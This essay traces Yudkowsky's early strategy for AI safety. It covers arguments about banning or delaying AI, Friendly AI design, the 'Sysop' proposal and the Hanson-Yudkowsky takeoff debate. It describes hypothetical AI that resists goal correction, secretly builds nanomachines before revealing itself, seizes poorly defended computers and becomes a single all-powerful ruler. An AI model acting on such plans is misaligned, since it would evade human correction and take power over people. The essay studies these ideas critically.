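Yudkowsky thought a failed attempt to ban AI would be worse than no attempt. If campaigners changed public opinion but not the law, they would spread the idea that AI was evil, and fewer people would listen to the institute's ideas about making it good. If they won enough power to start banning it, open academic work on Friendliness would end. The remaining projects would move out of public view, and the lead would pass to countries or groups less likely to care about safety.

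He granted that such a ban would "considerably slow down AI relative to computing power". He saw this as another drawback, because he thought AI would be more dangerous if it arrived when computing power was abundant. So even in 2001 he thought bans would delay AI, but that the delay would be harmful.

His alternative was selective support, which meant choosing a preferred technology and speeding up its development. Supporters' efforts add up, and even the first supporters can do some good immediately, whereas a campaign for a law may achieve nothing until it has enough political power to pass it. The institute practised selective support by starting its own Friendly AI project, urging other projects to adopt Friendliness, and spreading *Creating Friendly AI* as widely as it could.

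This is true of persuasion, since each researcher who starts to take safety seriously may reduce the danger a little. It is less true of the institute's own AI project, because an unfinished seed AI protects nobody and a finished one may be useless if a hostile AI is already running. Although the institute did not need a certain level of political power, it had to reach a very high technical threshold before anybody else did.

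Supporting only safe AI is also difficult because it has so much in common with dangerous AI. Yudkowsky expected even an all-out project to spend at least ten times as many programming hours on the rest of the AI as on its Friendliness. That larger share of the work would go into making AI possible, and any of it that leaked could also help careless builders.

In 2002 Nick Bostrom named a similar policy "differential technological development." Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, describes it in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) as speeding up protective technologies while slowing down hazardous ones. The slowing down was an important addition, because Yudkowsky's policy consisted almost entirely of speeding things up. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and a theory of how to make it safe is twelve years away. The theory can arrive first if researchers finish it more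 than two years sooner, or if something delays dangerous AI by more than two years. Bostrom's policy allows either method or both, which is useful if safety research is hard to speed up.

### Unanimous, majority and local strategies

In the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate for them to work.

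| Kind of strategy | Who has to cooperate | Example | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everyone able to cause the disaster | Halting a technology for good | Impossible |
| Majority | Most of a large group, such as a country's voters | Slowing a technology down | Difficult, and takes decades |
| Local | One group with enough talent and money | Speeding a technology up | Usually the most plausible |

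He admitted that raising $100 million is hard, but said it is far easier than bringing about global political change. A successful movement needs luck and many people who devote their whole lives to it. History books leave out the movements that failed, which far outnumber those that succeeded.

A majority strategy, which needs most people but not everyone to comply, can work for AI only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. A law might then require researchers to publish their safety methods, or punish those whose AIs did damage. Yudkowsky believed that whether one defector could cause a catastrophe depended on what kinds of minds are possible, which no law could change. He thought it likely that AI would improve in sharp jumps, so that a single project could determine everyone's future, and he therefore favoured a local strategy.

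The chapter is more open to delaying AI than *Creating Friendly AI* is. Yudkowsky advised people to work out how much they can speed up or slow down each technology, and then to ask which should come first. By his classification, postponing AI by five years is difficult, while stopping it forever is impossible.

The number of people who must cooperate also doesn't show how hard their task is. For the local strategy to succeed, somebody would have to build a Friendly AI correctly on the first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. One faster rival could ruin this plan, just as one defector could ruin a ban. The local strategy's real advantage is that the builder would have to beat the rivals only once, while a ban would have to hold permanently.

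Grace complained that people who worried about AI judged building a benevolent AI and slowing AI down by different standards. She said they would try to design a godlike, perfectly good machine because the task was important and they were clever, but thought it delusional to try to coordinate large numbers of people. She thought it far from obvious that slowing AI down was the harder task.

### If a ban cannot last for ever

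Even if Yudkowsky was right that somebody will build superintelligence eventually, a delay could still be worthwhile. Grace suspected that people worried about AI tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. She pointed out that one extra year gives humanity eight billion person-years, of which only a tiny part has to be useful. Governments and public opinion can also change in that time, and a first year of delay might help to secure a second.

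In a footnote she quoted Bostrom's 2014 "technological completion conjecture", that people will obtain every important capability technology can provide unless research effectively ceases. Even if this is true, it doesn't establish when they will obtain any particular capability.

Yudkowsky was still making the old argument in a passage that Grace also quoted. He wrote that if the strongest organisations all held back, this would only delay the deadline for solving the safety problem, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. MIRI later demanded something close to that worldwide stop.

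Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly it makes AI safer and on what else could go wrong in the meantime. The inequality that compared building AI before and after nanotechnology also covers a delay of one year. Let *h* be the chance that some other disaster ends civilisation in that year, *r* the risk from a superintelligence that someone builds now, and *q* the risk from one that they build a year later. Rearranged, the inequality shows that waiting is better when

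*r* − *q* > *h* × (1 − *q*)

So a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least the risk from everything else that year.

In his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith put the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%, and an average person's yearly chance of dying at 0.75%. To improve the odds of survival, a delay therefore only has to reduce the risk from AI by between about 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, depending on whose survival matters. He thought this would be quite easy for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, an AI company, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

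Yudkowsky's fears in 2000 lead to a very different result. If *h* is 10%, the chance of destruction within fifteen years is about 79%, which is roughly what he seems to have expected from nanotechnology. With *q* at 20%, a year's delay would then have to reduce the risk from AI by more than eight percentage points to be worthwhile, which few delays could do. His dismissal of delay therefore depended heavily on the failed nanotechnology forecast, and much less on whether a ban could last forever.

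Bostrom has also argued against long delays. Carlsmith reports that in 2026 Bostrom considered only the interests of people now alive and concluded that they would gain from a delay of a few years at most, since many of them would die while waiting for the benefits. This holds even if the initial risk from superintelligence is 99%, because the argument depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith favours a longer delay because he gives great weight to future generations. But he warns that people who refuse to restart AI development until they have something like a proof of safety may wait too long.

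### When a partial ban is worse than none

Yudkowsky's best argument against a ban is that it would mostly restrain careful builders. Suppose an AI from a careful builder has a 30% chance of destroying everyone, and one from a careless builder has a 60% chance. If the careful builder has a 75% chance of finishing first without a ban, the total risk is 37.5%. If a partial ban cut the careful builder's chance of finishing first to 25% and changed nothing else, the total risk would rise to 52.5%.

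With these invented numbers, the ban makes careless builders 50 percentage points more likely to win. Their AI is 30 points more dangerous than careful builders' AI, so the ban adds 15 points of risk. It is still better than no ban if the extra time makes both builders' AIs safer by more than 15 points.

The harm also depends on how much safer the careful builder is. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, the two builders are about equally dangerous, and it matters little which one wins. Grace made this point about racing in general, arguing that a victory for safety-minded designers is futile if they have no method that works.

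She also modelled a contest in which one side puts all its effort into speed, while the other can do safety research that is half as useful to its opponent as to itself. With the numbers she chose, the second side did best to put all its effort into safety, even though this reduced its own chance of winning from 50% to zero, because its research made the likely winner much safer. She had chosen this case because it sounded like one in which both sides should race. She admitted that her models probably weren't very good.

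Other countries may also have less reason to cheat than Yudkowsky assumed. In another of Grace's examples, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and both players lose ten units instead. Your expected result is then:

| | The other player builds | The other player refrains |
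|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You refrain** | −10 | 0 |

Each player should build if the other builds and refrain if the other refrains. In an ordinary arms race, each side should build regardless of what the other does. Game theorists call the situation in the table a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but must settle for hares if they hunt alone. With the same payoffs, a player who puts the chance of destruction below 45% should always build, and one who puts it above 90% should never build. Between those figures, each should copy the other.

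Carlsmith argues that in a stag hunt, people who expect their rivals to build AI have a reason to build it too, so believing that the race is inevitable can help cause it. He also recognizes the main weakness of this hopeful model, that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will build AI anyway.

This is why the number of players matters so much. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, two players will both hold back 98% of the time, but a hundred players will all hold back only 37% of the time. In Yudkowsky's progression from governments to small groups to lone programmers, the number of players steadily grows. That growth is a strong reason to doubt that a ban could last for ever, but a much weaker reason to doubt a ban that starts while only a few organisations can build the most advanced AI.

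### The record of restraint

People have sometimes left useful technologies alone, and human cloning is among the clearest cases on Grace's list. Scientists in many countries have barely pursued cloning or the genetic modification of people, although Grace thinks these could make a country more competitive and governments never explicitly agreed to avoid them. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

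That is more restraint than Yudkowsky predicted in 2001, when the most restraint he would concede was that cloning might survive as a secretive business in poor countries. But the gene-editing case also shows that a general prohibition can fail to stop one determined person. The world could tolerate that breach, but if AI is as Yudkowsky described it, the world might not recover from the first breach.

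Biological weapons, which Joy called a "shining example", have the same problem. The United States renounced them and a 1972 treaty banned them, but the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years. The treaty may well have reduced the number of countries with such weapons, which was worth doing. However, it did not reliably stop a powerful government from cheating, and an AI ban would need to do that.

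Nuclear testing turned out better than Joy had reason to expect. In the twenty-five years after the Senate's 1999 vote on the test-ban treaty, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion, even though the treaty had not come into force. It helped that such explosions are hard to hide. Joy noted that the nature of atomic tests and the ease of measuring radioactivity had made monitoring easier. Research on a new AI algorithm produces no comparable signal.

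Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more study. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he reports that governments have considered or started about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for 250 years. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

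Two of Maas's cases concern AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year program to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Maas also thinks that early choices of hardware and funding may have delayed neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, by decades. Nobody was trying to make AI safer in either case, but both suggest that the timing of AI has depended on choices that could have gone differently.

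Maas believes that such lists are too short, since people forget the weapons that nobody built. Later observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. But people can make the opposite mistake and take a technology's failure for restraint. Gietelink Oldenziel objected to Maas's claim that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Batteries stored roughly five times as much energy for their weight or size in 2020 as in 1990, so the electric cars of a century ago may simply have been worse, which would make them weak evidence of restraint.

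Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a related complaint in a reply to Grace. She had listed ways of slowing AI, from reducing investment in computers to moving researchers into safety work, and he did not think all of them were really about slowing AI down. The disagreement is partly about words, but a long list of delays is weak evidence for a worldwide ban if most of the entries are something milder.

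Maas thinks AI will be harder to restrain than most of the technologies he studied. Projects were easiest to abandon when they needed long development without profitable products along the way, belonged to a single institution, or were unpopular with the public. In 2022 he judged these features absent or weaker in AI. His cases refute the idea that people build every profitable or militarily useful machine as soon as they can. They offer much less support for a ban that works only if nobody breaks it. He calls restraint a backup strategy.

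### How long could a modern ban last?

Yudkowsky assumed in 2001 that nobody could control the supply of computing power without turning the whole world away from computers. The most advanced AI now depends on specialised chips, which a handful of companies make with extremely expensive equipment, and on large data centres that need a lot of electricity. Carlsmith thinks governments can count and inspect these chips and data centres. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer.

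Better algorithms would gradually undermine such a ban. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. One with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. If the trend somehow continued, one with a millionth would take about thirteen years, which is roughly when Yudkowsky's lone hacker could catch up.

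Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer computers for experiments, although AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Governments could also lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improved, but each reduction would extend the ban to more computers, and governments would have to watch more people.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about laws within one country than about agreements between rivals. A national regulator can examine a company's confidential evidence that its AI is safe without sharing that evidence with competitors, much as regulators do for aircraft. An international body would have to let Chinese staff examine American secrets, or American staff examine Chinese ones, and each government would expect the other to steal them. The body could avoid this problem by approving nothing, but then there would be no agreed way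 to end the ban.

Governments might instead use force. Carlsmith discusses a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which countries deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. He finds it dangerously unstable, since it would fail if any country learned to defend itself. A single dominant country could impose a ban on the rest, but it would hold enormous power over everyone else's future.

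The surveillance needed to find every secret research group would also be frightening. Carlsmith accepts that this may rule out a pause lasting decades. He still thinks a pause of a few years is possible, and that the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research.

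## What they planned to build, and why being first would be enough

Yudkowsky wanted to build AI rather than ban it, so his case depended on having a design that a small group could finish. He had posted a half-complete one, *Coding A Transhuman AI*, in September 1998. In November 1999 he wrote that a "seed AI", a term he said he had invented, would keep redesigning itself until it ran out of hardware or became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology.

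### From a programming language to a mind

In June 1999, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building the AI. He answered that he first had to make sure there was an Internet capable of running it and a community of programmers capable of writing it. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he published seven months later, was largely a proposal for creating that community.

In the plan, Yudkowsky argued that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. A team that tried it alone would spend all its money on writing and debugging a few simple algorithms. He therefore wanted volunteers to develop the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may read, use and improve, while companies built products on top of it. He found the steps by starting from the finished seed AI and working backwards. These were the main ones, in the order of building:

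| Stage | What it would be |
|---|---|
| Flare | A programming language that makes programs easy to annotate |
| Aicore One | A basic AI that programmers extend with a module for each subject |
| Aicore Two | A rewritten version, with a worldwide pool in which AIs share what they learn |
| Self-optimising compiler | An AI that can rewrite any program, including itself, to run faster |
| Aicore Three | An AI whose modules learn to connect themselves |
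| Elisson | The seed AI |

Flare would store a program, its data and eventually its running state in XML, a text format for labelling information. People or AIs could then attach notes to any part of a program. Yudkowsky believed that people think in much the same way, by noting facts about things and applying rules of thumb to them.

Aicore would supply general reasoning, and programmers would add a "domdule" (domain module) for each subject. A complete domdule would let the AI represent things in that subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts relate to its goals, and invent designs. Someone who wanted software to analyse a company's cash flow would only have to describe how cash flow behaves. If the AI had already learned to look for anomalies in another subject, it could soon look for them in cash flow too.

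The most important subject was programming. Humans have a part of the brain for seeing but none for reading code, so Yudkowsky compared a programmer to a blind painter who works pixel by pixel. An AI with a good domdule for code could find bugs and make software cheaper to write. He thought companies would pay for that, since by his figure information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States. The same skill would bring the AI closer to understanding its own code, so developing the product would also advance the research it funded.

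A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions for the machine. An AI that could translate in both directions could read every part of itself and make itself faster. Yudkowsky predicted that this would produce a superbly optimised version of the same design, perhaps with some new tricks, that still could not do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. Elisson would also need a "spark of creativity", and Yudkowsky expected this last stage to take more brainpower than any earlier research project.

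Yudkowsky's main evidence that anyone could do this was Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko worked with rules of thumb, some of which could change other rules, and it produced new results in fields from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the best existing example of a seed AI and the only attempt anyone had made to build a whole mind. He found this "oddly comforting", because there was no long history of failure.

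If Eurisko was the only relevant experiment, the only program that had tried to improve its own thinking had stopped well short of human ability. Perhaps it needed more computing power and a better design, as Yudkowsky supposed, but he could not tell from a single case how much more.

He estimated that about $100,000 would be enough to start, and that $300,000 would fund the project for at least three years. The money would pay one developer to work on Flare and him to work on Aicore. He hoped for a first release of Flare within a year, an AI that did something impressive in two to three years, and a substantial number of users after four. That left six years for everything else before his 2010 target. He called all these times wild guesses. He didn't think two programmers could reach the Singularity by themselves, but they were supposed to start an industry that could.

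### From an industry to one small team

On 18 May 2000 Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a new version of his design, with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The document was roughly 30,000 words long (180 kilobytes). In a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he described it as a discussion of how to build a general intelligence and of the special problems of an AI that rewrites its own source code.

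On 1 September, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan as obsolete, partly because the institute now existed and partly because the new paper had changed his strategy. In a note at the top, he explained that he now understood seed AI better and might be able to build one with fewer resources. The institute no longer intended to work through open source. Instead, a private team would develop the seed AI in three stages, and the institute might not need an AI industry at all. He kept the old plan in case seed AI proved harder than he expected.

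In January, a mind was thought too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build, but by September it seemed that a private team might manage it. Nobody had built anything in the meantime. The new evidence was a paper by the man who had made the January estimate, and he had not tested its theory by writing a working program.

The change made the strategy more coherent. An open-source industry would have given the parts of a powerful AI to everybody, including people who didn't care whether it was benevolent. Yudkowsky had already worried in the plan that AI in every program might be "nearly as bad as nanotechnology". He was not afraid of people copying his Aicore ideas from the web, because he thought anyone bright enough to implement them without his help would also be bright enough to make good strategic decisions. But people can run and modify finished software without being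 nearly as clever as whoever wrote it. A private team could keep its lead, though it would lose the volunteers who were supposed to do most of the work.

### An AI that wants its programmers to correct it

The old plan included safety precautions, mostly in the later versions of Aicore. Yudkowsky published the full theory in June 2001 in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

He argued that Friendliness had to be the AI's own highest goal, and that everything else it wanted, including greater intelligence, had to be a means to that goal. Such an AI would have a reason to stay benevolent when it rewrote itself, because a less benevolent successor would do less good. He rejected the usual idea of building a powerful machine and then restraining it. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. A restraint that works only while the AI is less intelligent than its keepers, or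 believes something false, will fail as the AI improves.

But an AI would have the same reason to protect a mistaken goal. Suppose its programmers want people to be happy but tell it to make people smile. If smiling is its final goal, it should resist any correction, because the correction would lead to fewer smiles. Yudkowsky's answer was to make the AI regard its current description of Friendliness as an imperfect attempt to capture what its programmers had in mind. It would treat what they told it as evidence of what they meant, so it would welcome a correction as better evidence.

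The programmers might have to correct the AI's source code as well as its beliefs. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to understand this, and that it could not yet replace them by guessing what they would say. If it started to improve faster than they could guide it, it should slow down and show them any changes that had built up unnoticed. He called this a "controlled ascent".

He thought an AI that really understood why it should slow down would gain little from the precaution, because it would probably already be Friendly enough to improve at any speed. He thought a less complete AI could still accept a request to slow down if it had an ethical rule to do so and believed that it might be wrong about itself.

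Yudkowsky's quick summary of what a Friendly AI should do included ending "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he did not want programmers to write a list of approved actions. He imagined a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both really want fewer accidents, so an AI that knows this can find out which side is safer and choose it. He hoped for an AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, and that would redesign itself if somebody later found a better theory than his.

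That example makes the task look easier than it is, because the two parties agree about what they want, and people who disagree about abortion or animals often don't. Yudkowsky admitted he couldn't think of any interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in such practical terms.

The two things he wanted from the AI can also conflict. An AI that can overrule mistaken programmers has to judge when they are mistaken, and if its judgement is bad, it may reject the correction that would have fixed it. Treating the programmers' words as evidence does not remove this danger, because an AI can always decide that other evidence outweighs them.

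### What benevolence would cost

A careful project has to do extra work, which could let a careless one finish first. Yudkowsky thought the delay would be small, because he estimated that the rest of the AI would take ten times as many programming hours as Friendliness. If the rest took a team five years, Friendliness would add six months at most, even if the same people did it afterwards. He expected differences in money and talent between projects to matter much more.

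The strategy depended on this estimate. If making an AI benevolent took as long as making it intelligent, a careful team would need to work about twice as fast as its rivals to keep up with them. But as Yudkowsky wrote, the figure was a prediction from his theory, and no one could compare the two parts because neither had been built.

The estimate also applied only while computing power was limited. With a great surplus of it, teaching an AI Friendliness would become most of the programmers' work, so he thought humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. If each project had a 5% chance of cheating, the chance that all of them behaved well would be about 60% with ten projects and less than 1% with a hundred.

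Today's leading AI systems are closer to that unfavourable case than to the one he hoped for. Their developers train a large neural network, adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, instead of writing out a goal system by hand. Nobody can simply read the network's goals from those numbers. An estimate of the work needed to write a good goal into a designed mind is therefore a poor guide to the work needed to make a trained one benevolent.

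### What a single success would do

Being first would be enough only if a hostile first superintelligence could destroy humanity and a Friendly one could stop later hostile ones. Yudkowsky later called this a "first-mover effect". Both conditions require the first AI to get very far ahead, so his argument depended on a hard takeoff.

In the plan, Yudkowsky argued that an AI would pass quickly through the human level. Evolution produced human intelligence without help from the minds it was producing, whereas a seed AI would be improving itself, and he saw no reason why the two processes should level off in the same place. He added that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, so an AI approaching human intelligence should suddenly become much better at programming itself. He thought an AI was unlikely to stop at roughly human ability. If that happened, the institute would have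 to "grit our teeth", announce it and hope for the best.

This is a good argument that nothing special should stop an AI at the human level, but a weaker one that the AI would pass that level quickly, since it could also pass it slowly. The comparison with Neanderthals suggests that small differences between brains can matter a great deal, but we can't infer from it how hard each further improvement would be for an AI to find.

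Under Yudkowsky's plan, if the institute's own computers were too slow, it would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If even the best machine was inadequate, the team would go back to research until someone built a better one. Once the AI was intelligent enough, it would need a nanotechnology laboratory, which he wanted to have ready in the basement, with a microscope that can move single atoms, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins.

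He guessed that full nanotechnology would then take a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most, though he said he was no expert and could be completely wrong. The AI's tiny machines would multiply in secret, and the AI would reveal itself only once there were enough of these "guardians" to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave an example of how thought alone might lead to such machines. An AI that had solved protein folding, or how a chain of amino acids takes its shape, could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020, but molecular nanotechnology did not follow within weeks or even years. Designing proteins that work together as a factory is much harder, though a superintelligence might be able to do it. Still, his example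 made the step from an intellectual breakthrough to a physical one look shorter than it has turned out to be.

By 2001 he called the AI he hoped for a "Transition Guide", meaning a Friendly AI above human level that could influence the world in ways no group of people could. He believed it should become as powerful as possible as fast as possible. He argued that people rightly fear power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, but that an AI would have no such tendency unless someone put it there. He said his conclusion depended strictly on that claim, and he wanted the AI to be able to reject it.

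Yudkowsky also considered a slower future in which Friendly AIs with roughly human abilities took ordinary jobs. Such an AI might work enthusiastically on defences against nanotechnology and refuse to design weapons. This would do some good, but it would not stop another group from building something hostile. Being first would be enough only if the AI became a Transition Guide.

### The Sysop and the deck of cards

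Yudkowsky thought the Transition Guide would probably turn itself into a "Sysop", short for system operator, which would do for the Solar System what an operating system does for a computer. People could do as they liked with whatever matter they owned. If someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail and return an error, like an illegal operation on a computer.

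He imagined the Sysop offering everyone alive an equal share of the Solar System and a choice between uploading and staying on Earth. Uploaded people might make so many copies of themselves that they fell into poverty within seconds, so he suggested requiring anyone who created a new person to give that person a minimum amount of computing power.

Yudkowsky argued for having only one superintelligence by considering an alternative from *Diaspora*, a Greg Egan novel in which most people live as software in many independent communities, or "polises". He imagined every new superintelligence founding a polis with its own idea of Friendliness, and raised two objections. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressor can destroy everyone it can reach. If defence is easier, no one can rescue the inhabitants of a polis whose rulers create people to torture them.

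He illustrated the first objection with a list of superintelligences arriving one after another. Most are good, and the two he calls evil keep to themselves and do outsiders no harm. The fifteenth is an aggressor that consumes everyone not protected by an existing superintelligence. He compared the sequence to turning over cards, where anyone who turns over enough will eventually reach the ace of spades.

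The arithmetic supports him. If each new superintelligence has a 2% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of avoiding one is about 74% after fifteen arrivals and 13% after a hundred. A Sysop that stops all later arrivals leaves the risk at 2%. But this comparison assumes that friendly superintelligences do nothing about newcomers. Fourteen of them might inspect every new one before it started, which would protect people from aggressors without putting one mind in charge.

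The card argument is a reason to turn over as few cards as possible, but not a reason to think the first card will be a good one. If the first AI has a 40% chance of being hostile, making it all-powerful creates a 40% chance of losing everything, with no other superintelligence left to resist it. His case for a Sysop therefore relied entirely on his design for Friendliness.

Yudkowsky did not want programmers to decide whether there should be a Sysop. He regarded this as a question of fact. If it is unsafe to trust any single mind with so much power, he thought, a Friendly AI will find that out and arrange for several independent civilisations instead. A well-made AI might do so, but the plan would also let a badly made AI judge whether it was fit to rule.

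### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, the economist who had been on the Extropian list, doubted that a small team could get so far ahead of the world. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements private until it can enter and dominate most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. He pointed out that tools have always helped people make better tools, but that no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard, and replied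 that the company would need an innovation comparable to the first animal brains or human brains.

Hanson then gave a real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on the right thing. But they did not take over anything, and the team dispersed after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

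Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. Yudkowsky had given much the same reason in January 2000 for wanting an open-source industry.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the leading competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to be large if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if success depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be small if competitors can copy one another, share technical standards or need one another's products. The earliest form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, but the first farmers and the first industrialists did not. Hanson thought the difference was mainly that information had become much harder to keep private, which he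 found encouraging.

Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, most importantly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes part of its own means of production. Engelbart's team made better tools but still had the same brains, whereas a seed AI would produce a better designer. Yudkowsky focused mostly on recursivity and on how one win leads to another, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

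He also expected less copying between projects. Engelbart could share the mouse with fellow scientists, but projects with different values, racing for a decisive prize, would keep their work secret. An AI that seized poorly defended computers across the Internet might also defend them against other AIs. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and saw no reason why AIs would build on their own successes more than human teams with good tools do.

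Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different stages. Yudkowsky's reply is about what happens once a seed AI is working, and Engelbart is a poor comparison for that stage because nothing he invented could do his thinking for him. Hanson's point about thousands of small insights applies to the earlier question of whether a small team can get a seed AI working at all. Engelbart is much better evidence on that question. His group had a clear vision, a head start and working products, while the Singularity Institute in 2000 had only the vision.

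### Several teams close together

The leading AI developers are now much closer to one another than Yudkowsky's plan required. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long the best downloadable models took to match the best publicly available closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368 on a progress index. The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was 177 days behind.

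Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gave a ranking with four closed models at the top, followed by four open ones. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true leads could be longer.

This is closer to what Hanson expected from leaked information and shared standards than to one private team being far ahead. It does not settle how fast a takeoff would be, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about an AI that had begun to redesign itself. A lead of 93 days is enough if going from human level to superintelligence takes two weeks, but if it takes two years, several rivals will reach human level before the leader has finished, and the outcome will not depend on the first AI alone.

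Yudkowsky's estimate that Friendliness would add ten per cent to the work is also less reassuring if the lead is short. On a three-year project, that is about 110 days. A company that was 93 days ahead and did this work at the end would lose first place to an equally able rival that skipped it.

### What the institute produced

Flare was the only part of the January 2000 plan to become an official project. According to Timelines, the institute launched the project on 23 July 2001, with Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. Flare was a sensible place to start, since Yudkowsky thought it was the easiest and most conventional step, and the one he could most easily delegate. He had hoped a version good enough for AI work would be ready within one to two years. The institute acquired the domain flare.org that December and cancelled the project in 2003.

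Most of the institute's other output was writing. It issued guidelines on Friendly AI the day before *Creating Friendly AI* came out. In April 2002, Yudkowsky circulated a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a paper on how minds work. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what Friendliness should aim at. He joked that it would not be badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, then added that it had taken two days.

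The institute never released Aicore or built a seed AI. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky told a mailing list in April 2003, almost three years after the institute's founding, that it still needed "extremely bright programmers".

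## Why Yudkowsky decided in 2002 that he was not ready to build

Yudkowsky later said he realised in late 2002 that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone, and that he did not yet know how to design a safe one. In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed programmers, though he no longer thought he knew what they should write.

Yudkowsky told this story in a series of blog posts in September and October 2008. The most important is *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He was writing about six years after the events, and he was using them to teach a lesson. When he collected the posts as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017), he presented them as an illustration of irrational belief. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he admitted that he couldn't stand reading his old writing, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he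 wasn't sure of the order of events or even the years.

Accounts of the date vary. Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the final realisation to 2003, while one reader remembered most of it happening about a year earlier than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky also wrote that when he finished his paper on levels of organization, he had less than four months left in his old way of thinking. If he meant the draft he circulated in April 2002, the change came by August. His surviving messages from the time fit the general sequence better than any exact date.

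### Why he first thought any superintelligence would do

Yudkowsky recalled in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008) that he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and immediately knew he would spend his life trying to create one. When asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as a sign that people underrated intelligence. He reasoned that he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation and betrayal, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that a mind far more intelligent than humans would also be far more moral.

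By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. So if *m* is the probability that life has a meaning, then

value of an action = *m* × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − *m*) × 0

The last term is zero whatever anyone does, so people should act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so humanity needed a superintelligence to find it. Anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity had to be claiming either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right or wrong, in which case building the machine couldn't be wrong either.

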